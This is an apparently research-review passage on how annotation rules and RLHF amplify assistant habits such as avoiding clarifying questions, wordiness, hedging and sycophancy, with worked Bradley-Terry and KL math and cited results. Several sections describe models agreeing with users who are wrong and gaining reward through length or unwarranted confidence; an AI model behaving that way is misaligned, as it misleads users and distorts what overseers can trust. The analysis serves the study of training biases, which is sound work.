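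Some filters remove difficult cases even though no rule excludes those cases. *BenchPreS* (2026) is a benchmark for whether assistants apply a user's stored preferences only where they fit. Three people labeled each case, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. They dropped, for instance, cases where people could disagree about whether a distinctive formatting style suited a formal message. That makes sense for a test, which needs clear right answers, but a training set filtered this way would lose many of the borderline requests on which an assistant most needs practice.

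### From verdicts to rewards

An effort rule affects comparisons less than demonstrations, but raters can still carry it over from one job to the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that one team of about 40 contractors produced both the demonstrations and the comparisons for InstructGPT. If raters lose pay for asking questions in their demonstrations, they may well mark down a model that asks questions.

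Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about stress. They suggest that when workers move between labeling harmful content and ranking answers, under the same vendor and monitoring, the strain of one task may affect their verdicts on the other. They have not yet tested this. They point out that conditions shared by many raters can push verdicts in the same direction, so collecting more labels doesn't cancel the error and agreement checks don't catch it. A workforce-wide ban on questions would have the same effect, and raters who all obeyed it would agree with each other unusually well.

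The way companies collect comparisons can multiply the effect of a rater's habit. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair within each ranking. A rater who puts the only clarifying question last among nine answers creates eight pairs in which the question ranks lower.

To turn pairs into rewards, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on it too. It gives the chance that answer A beats answer B as

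$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the raters' verdicts as closely as possible. If raters prefer the direct answer to the clarifying question in 70% of pairs, the odds are 7 to 3, and the gap between the two rewards has to be $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

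Only the gap matters, since adding ten points to both rewards changes none of the predictions.

### How training enlarges a preference

The policy then trains to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is there because the reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data. The quantity to maximize is

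$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over the policy's answers. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are and equals zero only when they are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible policy is

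$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In other words, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. To see why this is the optimum, rewrite the quantity to maximize as $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second costs nothing only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, which adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs, aims at the same optimum.

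Suppose the starting model responds to a certain kind of request with a clarifying question 20% of the time and a direct answer 80% of the time, so the odds of a question are 1 to 4. With the reward gap of 0.85, training multiplies these odds by $(3/7)^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty β | Share of replies that ask a question | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1 in 5 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 1 in 10 |
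| 0.5 | 4.4% | 1 in 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 1 in 19,000 |

Raters chose the question in 30% of pairs, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the model almost never asks one, so the raters' moderate preference against questions has become a nearly fixed behavior in the model.

It's hard to say which row is closest to commercial practice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.02 for a system that generates and edits images, but $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Developers may also stop training long before the policy reaches the optimum. The table shows the direction of training and the largest effect it could have under ideal conditions.

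Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". They point out that without a penalty, a preference of 51% to 49% is enough for the policy to give only the majority's answer. The penalty prevents this but adds its own bias by pulling the policy toward whatever the starting model did. In the example, a policy that matched the raters would ask questions 30% of the time, but training at $\beta = 1$ lowers the rate from 20% to 9.7%, even though the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, which reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% on two small models.

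Matching the raters isn't always the right goal. Rafailov and colleagues note that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should not repeat it in half of its answers. Amplifying the majority's preference helps when the minority is mistaken but does harm when the minority is right about particular cases, as raters who prefer that the model ask a question may be when a request is vague.

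Filtering by agreement is meant to remove careless labels, but it also removes most of the evidence that some raters wanted a question, which makes the preference for direct answers even stronger. Suppose three raters judge each pair, each independently prefers the direct answer 70% of the time, and the company keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. All three choose the direct answer 34.3% of the time and the question 2.7% of the time, so the direct answer wins 93% of the remaining pairs. The reward gap triples to about 2.54, and at $\beta = 1$ the model asks a question in 1.9% of its replies instead of 9.7%.

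In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) experimentally tested a similar theory about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They gave a model questions in which the user suggested a false answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed had the higher average reward.

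They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a tilted reward changes behavior. The experiment began with finished reward models, so it can't show whether anything in the raters' instructions caused the tilt.

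Best-of-N can enlarge small preferences even more abruptly than the penalized method. If every direct answer scores even slightly above every question, a question is chosen only when all the replies are questions. For a model that asks 20% of the time, that happens on average once in 625 sets of four replies.

### Rules that close off later corrections

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a developer can always use comparisons to undo the effects of a rule on demonstrations. The best policy under the penalty can produce only answers that the starting model could already produce, and if rewards are bounded, the probability of those answers can change only by a limited amount. If the starting model never asks a question, rewarding questions at this stage will not teach it to ask them.

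Language models rarely give any sentence a probability of exactly zero, so "never" here means too rarely to appear in training. Suppose the demonstrations have lowered the question rate to 0.1%, and raters without a ban now prefer the question in 70% of pairs. The formula predicts that the rate will rise to only 0.23% at $\beta = 1$, but to 83% at $\beta = 0.1$. However, training can reward a question only after the policy has written one, which at first happens once in a thousand replies.

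The comparisons may not show whether raters would prefer a question. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, here a question and a direct answer, can shift the reward for one kind of reply relative to the other. Most of OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT used answers from models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. If such a model no longer asks questions, raters see hardly any mixed pairs and can rarely express a preference for a question. A rule that applied only to writers can therefore limit what raters later teach the model.

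### Why the reason for a rule disappears

Raters at two companies could choose the direct answer over the question in 70% of pairs for different reasons. At the first company, raters have no rule about questions and find the direct answer more useful in 70% of pairs. At the second, 40% of pairs go to raters who follow a ban on questions and always choose the direct answer, and the other 60% go to raters with no preference, who split evenly. The total is again 70%, because $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$.

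Both companies get the same reward gap and the same trained model because "users dislike questions" and "workers may not ask questions" produce the same labels. No one could tell from those labels whether they reflect a fact about users or a rule for workers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' verdicts but is not an input to the reward model. One of their examples is a public dataset from Anthropic. In one part, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and in another they chose the response that did not go along with a harmful request. A reward model trained on the combined data has no input showing which instruction the rater followed for a given pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their average chance of winning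 a comparison across all the hidden contexts, as in the Borda count voting system.

They also propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On the Anthropic data, it detected some conflicts between the two goals. At the second imaginary company, a wide range of scores for questions might warn the developer that the raters disagreed. It wouldn't identify the ban as the cause, since raters with different tastes could produce the same range.

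*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how its researchers curated a preference dataset, calls it a fundamental flaw that such data include both responses but don't record which difference decided the choice. Demonstrations provide even less information about this because they include no rejected response for comparison.

A developer can tell the causes apart once the data include different contexts. If users only dislike needless questions, a question should lose when the request is clear and win when the request lacks an essential fact, such as the recipient of an email. If raters follow a blanket ban on questions, the question loses in both cases. A developer who collected some verdicts on vague requests without the ban would see the difference, and the reward model could learn it because it reads the prompt. The developer could also tell the reward model which version of the instructions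 the raters followed by adding it to the model's input.

Reward models may not make full use of such information. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers depends on a stated context. Each example has a counterpart with the same prompt and answers but a context that makes the other answer better. Existing models did better with the context than without it but often failed to take it fully into account, and training on these examples helped considerably. A developer would therefore need many matched cases in addition to a note of which rules applied.

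### Evidence that instructions reach the data

The best evidence for the first link concerns the examples in workers' instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of items, mostly questions, that crowdworkers wrote to test how well models understand language. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' items. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the workers' items.

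In five datasets, workers used the pattern more often than the instructions had. These are the first five rows below.

| Dataset | Pattern | Instruction examples | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | "Are you", "Would you", "Do you" | 72.2% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| DuoRC | "How", "How old", "What" or "Who" plus a verb such as "is" | 70.0% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| MultiRC | "What" plus a verb such as "is" | 14.3% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
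| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| ROPES | "Which" plus a verb such as "is" | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |
| DROP | "How many" yards, points, touchdowns and so on | 70.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| PIQA | "How do", "How can" | 66.7% | 43.7% | 42.9% |

ClariQ is a collection of clarifying questions, so even the way people ask for clarification can follow the examples they have read. Some of the other patterns, such as "What is", are weaker evidence, because many English questions begin that way and workers might have written them without any prompting. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own dataset's instructions.

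A small survey supports them more directly. Ten participants wrote questions for two of the tasks, using instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions about event duration when the instructions included examples, and in 38% when they did not. For the other task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of the questions when the instructions included examples, and in 8% when they did not.

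The researchers also tested whether the patterns affected models. For each of seven datasets, they trained models only on items that contained the pattern, then compared their scores on test items with and without it. The smaller models averaged 55.9 on items with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest, a drop of 24.5%. The score fell furthest on DROP, from 75.7 to 31.8. After training on the full datasets, which include other kinds of question, the average drop was 7.1%, and on DROP the model did slightly better without the pattern. Most of the weakness therefore came from the lack of items without the pattern in the training data.

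For larger models trained only on the pattern, the average decline was 8.3%. That average excludes DROP, on which the researchers tested just one model. Without DROP, the smaller models' decline is about 16%, so size still seems to help, but less than in the headline figures. In a second family of models, BART, size helped little, with declines of 27.9% for the smaller version and 22.2% for the larger.

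Parmar and colleagues' results support the links from instructions to data and from data to models for examples that workers copied, but not for rules that prohibited certain behavior. The finding applies most directly to sample answers such as Mercor's long reply about photosynthesis. The models were also much smaller than today's assistants, and the tests measured accuracy, not whether a model would adopt the pattern in its own writing.

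Even the layout of a labeling task can change the labels a model learns from. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They gave everyone the same definitions but randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. One layout put both choices on a single screen, while the others split them up or changed their order. The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share of offensive language labels from 51.6% to 59.0%. Both shares were lowest with the single screen, which needed the fewest clicks.

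Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each layout. The models' predictions differed too, most clearly for offensive language, where the single-screen models agreed least with the others. Yet models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from other layouts, so they had not simply learned each layout's quirks. *Annotation Sensitivity* studied classifiers, not assistants, but because it used random assignment, the differences can't be explained by different kinds of people working under different designs. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that task design also affects language models that label data, shifting their results by about 5.6 percentage points, roughly twice as much as for humans.

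### Hedging in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation of this kind for a fault in their own assistant, InstructGPT, which could hedge too much. When asked a simple question, it sometimes said there was no one answer and listed several, even when the context made one fairly clear. They suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to favor them too.

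This is a conjecture. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a second model on labels from raters without the instruction, or report how often hedged answers won. Raters might have preferred hedging anyway, since it's harder to show that a cautious answer is wrong. However, OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluation penalized a hedged reply to a false premise.

The request for humility was also an output criterion, not a way to make raters work harder, but it is relevant because the instruction seems to have spread beyond its intended use. OpenAI presumably wanted its model to admit uncertainty where there was some, but the model also hedged on questions with a clear answer. If the conjecture is right, the model learned from the labels that raters preferred hedging, but not when hedging was appropriate. A ban on questions could spread from lazy replies to sensible ones in the same way.

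Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT tended to accept false premises for a different reason, which was that the training set contained too few prompts with such premises for the model to learn how to handle them. They believed that adversarial data collection, in which people write prompts to make the model fail, could greatly reduce both hedging and the acceptance of false premises. For hedging, that would mean adding simple questions on which raters would clearly rank a hedged answer below a direct one.

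## Rules about length and wordy answers

A minimum length is the easiest effort rule to enforce, and wordiness is the best-measured habit that such a rule could explain. But an assistant could also become wordy because raters prefer long answers, or because reinforcement learning turns a mild preference into a strong one. Researchers have studied both causes in some detail, and together they can make a model wordy even where nobody has set a minimum length.

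### Length and reward in 2023

Developers had noticed for years that answers grow longer during reinforcement learning, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained Llama-7B, a small open model, on three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, human raters had compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical answers at Stack Exchange determined the labels. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers under different prompts, one of which might ask for unhelpful output, and the label depended only on the prompts.

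| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human raters | Upvotes | Prompts |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

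Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band, to separate the effect of length from other effects. Almost no reward gain remained on WebGPT. More remained on Stack, probably because those answers were already close to the maximum length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The resulting models did about as well as the normally trained ones. The judges were language models standing in for human raters, and they may favor long answers themselves, but length alone did not determine their judgments. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, although these answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the model trained on length alone.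 The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to lengthen its answers with real description.

### How a slight skew grows

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that correlated strongly with length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.72.

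Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking how the reward model scored each pair during training. On most pairs, it never scored either answer clearly higher, so it had apparently failed to learn why raters preferred one. Where it did score one answer clearly higher, raters had usually preferred the longer one, and where it clearly favored the wrong answer, they had usually preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to learn, and it can dominate the scores when better reasons for a preference are hard to detect.

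Reinforcement learning then enlarges the skew again. Suppose a starting model's answers average 100 tokens and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 30. Suppose also that the reward rises by a fixed amount $a$ with each token and depends on nothing else. To match raters who choose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, $a$ has to be about 0.0067. Under the formula for the best policy, the average length then increases by

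$$\frac{a\sigma^2}{\beta}.$$

With a drift penalty $\beta$ of 1, that comes to 6 tokens. With a penalty of 0.1, it is about 60, which brings the average to 160 tokens. Only about one in 45 of the original answers reached that length.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports a similar jump in a trained model. In a dataset of summaries, the preferred ones were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but reinforcement learning roughly doubled the length of the model's summaries. In a dataset of assistant answers, lists appeared in roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, but in about half of the trained model's output. Averaging the scores of several reward models didn't prevent either change, because their scores all had the same error.

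When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead of raters' preferences, summaries became shorter and left out more numbers. Reinforcement learning therefore has no built-in tendency to lengthen answers. It amplifies whatever behavior is rewarded, and rewards learned from preferences are usually higher for longer answers.

### Wordiness without a minimum length

The Stack Exchange and RLCD datasets both favor long answers more than WebGPT does, although no vendor gave Stack Exchange's voters a minimum length and nobody compared the answers in RLCD. Other human data show a skew of about the same size. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longer answer won 58% of the test pairs in Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate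 that a language model told to favor length reproduced 57.1% of visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on models' answers.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the preference data behind ChatGLM, a Chinese assistant. Raters judged helpfulness and safety, using criteria that covered accuracy, logic, fluency and whether the answer met every requirement of the prompt. Length was not among these criteria, but the team still found that people tended to prefer longer, well-structured answers.

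Most of the published guidelines go further and warn raters against padding. There is less evidence on whether such warnings work. In the experiments for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), some raters checked answers for a fixed list of errors and scored overall quality, while others gave only the overall score. The overall scores from raters who checked for errors followed the listed errors more closely, but raters still preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Pointing out faults seems to make raters stricter about them without removing a general preference for longer answers.

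The preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, because they often contain more of what the user needs. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 as the judge. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer repeated three times lost to a single copy, and answers padded with unrelated detail lost by a wide margin. The judge was mostly responding to information, which tends to increase with length.

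People may respond to length differently from GPT-4, though *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found them fairly similar. When two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, model judges chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and humans chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words.

More information doesn't always make an answer better. In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, even when they did no better on the criteria most important for safety.

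Assistants can therefore become wordy without a ban on short answers, though a ban could make them wordier. Most of this evidence comes from raters comparing answers, while a minimum length mainly affects people who write demonstrations. If those people pad their answers, the model is already wordy when reinforcement learning begins, and training on preferences can then lengthen its answers further. None of these studies trained one model on demonstrations with a minimum length and another on demonstrations without one, so nobody knows how much such a rule would add.

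### The hurried rater

Raters with no time to check facts may take length as a sign of effort and quality, much as vendors do when they set a minimum length.

If hurried raters use this shortcut, raters should choose the longer answer more often under a tight time limit. A company could test this by showing the same pairs to two randomly assigned groups, one with two minutes per pair and the other with ten. No published study appears to have done this.

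The closest study is *Cascading Biases* (2022), which looked for signs that people writing questions about a text were taking shortcuts, such as spending very little time on the task or habitually choosing the first option. These signs barely correlated with the length of the text (average correlations were between 0.08 and 0.12). The experiment doesn't show how people who take shortcuts would judge a long answer.

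Hurry is probably not the whole explanation, because Stack Exchange's voters have no timer and model judges don't get tired. But model judges may have learned their preference from hurried people, since developers train many of them on human verdicts.

### Corrections

Developers can correct for length by asking raters to score it separately, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer's verbosity scale. The developer can then decide how much to penalize wordiness, instead of leaving each rater to weigh it. But Lamparth and colleagues note that scores for separate qualities remain correlated. A rater impressed by a long answer may still give it a higher score for helpfulness.

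Hou and colleagues instead balanced the data. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, then evened out each group so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter. If the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 pairs in a group, for instance, a developer could discard 200 of those 600. Narrower groups remove more of the bias, but the team found that some remained.

When Singhal and colleagues tried a similar method, the results depended on the dataset. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length nearly disappeared. The trained model's answers fell to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and beat the normally trained model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model then agreed with raters on only 52.6% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, so it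 had learned almost nothing about their preferences apart from length.

Other methods separate length from quality inside the reward model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a large model alongside a much smaller one. They scrambled the small model's input to hide the meaning of the text, so it picked up simple patterns such as length. They then discarded the small model and used only the large model's scores. *ODIN* (2024) describes a single reward model that produces separate scores for length and quality. Training uses only the quality score.

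Zhao and colleagues found that the reward rises steeply with length among short answers, then flattens, and sometimes falls slightly for very long ones, whereas many corrections assume that each extra word adds the same amount. They fit this curve with a small model and train the reward model to stop following it. The corrected reward model was more accurate on pairs that the shorter answer had won, less accurate on pairs that the longer had won, and slightly less accurate overall. Some loss is to be expected, because the longer answer wins 58% of the time in the test, which gives an advantage to a model that favors length.

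Efforts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model would score both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. The oldest of the five favored the wordy version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated their data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who uses such a reward model could end up with an assistant that is too brief, whatever its raters were told about length.

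### When the pressure moves elsewhere

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues showed that successfully correcting for length can create a different problem. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They tested three penalties, with four training runs for each.

| Reward points deducted per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
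|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a standard multiple-choice test showed no harm. But when the models had to write their own answers to trivia questions, those trained with the largest penalty were right less often and stated higher confidence. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their levels before training, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change.

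Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They suggest that a length penalty discourages expressing doubt, which takes extra words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. A policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more can still gain some by sounding sure. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. The result comes from one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the accuracy under the largest penalty is uncertain (95% interval 29% to 52%).

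Standard checks can miss such problems. Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across answers to many prompts, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correction did not remove the length bias that affects its choices. The team also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found none with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias during training.

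A model's habits can be hard to trace to the rules its raters followed. An assistant could become overconfident because its developer corrected for wordiness, even if the labeling guidelines told raters to reward honest doubt.

### Recent assistants

Assistants were still wordy at the end of 2025. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest reply they considered sufficient and counted how many more characters each model used. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added details such as Jupiter's diameter.

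The table shows the median number of extra characters for five OpenAI models, all among the ten least wordy in the test.

| Model | Unclear messages | Simple facts | One-line code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 | 75.7 |
| o3 | 96.5 | 47 | 109.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

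GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy of the 76 models tested. Among the 57 with a known release date, newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation was weak (0.21) and models released at about the same time differed widely. The cause can't be determined from this test, since companies have changed their raters, reward models and training methods since 2023, and any of these changes could have made answers longer.

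Borisov and colleagues measured how long answers were but not how much the length bothers people, although they cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events. They also ran the models without the hidden instructions that companies add in their own apps, and those instructions may include requests for shorter replies. Models released in 2026 may behave differently.

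GPT-5.2 was brief when asked for a line of code but added far more text when a message was unclear, such as "fix this" with nothing attached. For most such messages, the shortest sufficient reply was a question about what the user needed.

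## Rules about asking questions and models that guess

"What do you mean?" is a sensible reply to "fix this", but a rater could also send it for almost any other prompt and still get paid. Suppose a vendor pays $5 per demonstration and a careful answer takes 15 minutes. A careful rater would earn $20 an hour, while one who pastes in a stock question every 30 seconds could earn $600.

A project manager can't tell an honest question from a lazy one by looking at the reply alone, because the two may use exactly the same words. Someone has to read the prompt and decide whether it lacked necessary information, which takes time and invites disputes. It is much easier to have the software reject any submission that consists only of a question. The client also gets little from a bare question, because in a one-off writing task there is no user to reply, and the client has paid for a prompt without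 an answer.

Asking questions doesn't require much understanding, either. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) points out that ELIZA, a psychotherapy chatbot from 1966, relied heavily on clarifying and follow-up questions without any model of how people come to understand each other.

Instead of banning questions, a manager could require raters to name the missing fact in their question, or to write the user's likely reply and then the full answer, so that asking takes as much work as answering. The best-known published guidelines don't ban questions, so the idea that vendors do so in private remains a guess. Researchers have more detailed measurements of models' habit of guessing instead of asking, which such a ban might explain.

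### How often models asked

Shaikh and colleagues compared models with people in conversations where questions matter. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English by chat, or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write its own version.

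GPT-4 then sorted the messages by type. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgment is a message such as "I see". In one English lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 said that was great to hear and that leading a class was a big responsibility.

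Shaikh and colleagues report that follow-up questions were on average 64.3% less frequent in GPT-3.5's messages than in human ones. The gap was wide in emotional support (10.8% of GPT-3.5's messages against 27.9% of human ones) and persuasion (1.7% against 8.2%), but almost absent in the English lessons (11.6% against 12.0%). A simple average of the three relative gaps is only 48%, so the 64.3% figure presumably weights them differently.

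People didn't ask many clarifying questions either. These made up 3.8% of the teachers' messages, 3.1% of the supporters' and 0.3% of the persuaders'. GPT-3.5 asked none in emotional support or persuasion. In the lessons, it asked about 85% fewer than the teachers did.

A model could also ask as often as people do but at the wrong moments. To check this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, GPT-3.5 and the humans averaged about 11 for follow-up questions and 0.2 for clarifying questions. Agreement between humans was also imperfect, averaging about 37.5 across the three types of message in the emotional support conversations.

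The researchers ran more models on the emotional support conversations. The first row of the table shows agreement between humans, and the other rows show agreement with the human supporters.

| Who wrote the messages | Follow-up questions | Agreement | Clarifying questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 36 | 3.1% | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 29.4% | 22 | 0.1% | 0 |
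| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8% | 12 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 11 | 0.4% | −1 |
| Mistral, after supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% | 18 | 0.5% | 12 |
| Mistral, after preference training | 16.0% | 15 | 0.9% | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, told to ask | 42.3% | 26 | 1.2% | −2 |

GPT-3.5 Instruct, which OpenAI trained with an older procedure, asked follow-up questions about as often as people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 asked fewer than half as many. Because OpenAI keeps the details of its training private, outsiders can't tell whether raters contributed to the drop.

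The last row shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's results when the researchers told it to ask clarifying questions when necessary and to use follow-ups to continue the conversation. It asked about 50% more follow-up questions than the human supporters. It added only a few clarifying questions, and their timing matched the humans' slightly less often than chance. The model could evidently ask questions when told to, but the instruction did not teach it when to ask them.

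These conversations differ from most requests to an assistant because a follow-up question in emotional support may itself be helpful, while someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula wants the formula. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how models take part in a conversation than of how often they guess at a vague task.

### What preference training changed

Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to find out which stage of training was responsible. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations from UltraChat, then trained it directly on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and repeated the emotional support simulations with every version.

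Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on agreement with humans about when to ask. Agreement fell over the course of preference training, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgments. With only ten versions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a modest effect of supervised fine-tuning could have gone unnoticed.

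After preference training, the model's rate of follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0%. Its rate of clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a rise within the margin of error, but the timing of those questions became less like a human supporter's.

The researchers then looked for a cause in the data and found that 13.77% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. If questions occurred independently in the two answers of a pair, then when only one answer contained a question, the other won roughly 58% of the time. Reinforcement learning can greatly enlarge this mild preference. The count includes any question, even a closing line such as "Would you like another example?"

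A language model chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, so no effort rule for human raters can have caused the gap directly. Such a rule could have caused it indirectly if the labeling model had learned from people who marked questions down, but the dataset contains no evidence of this. UltraChat is also synthetic, so the supervised fine-tuning result is weak evidence of what would happen with demonstrations from raters who aren't allowed to ask questions.

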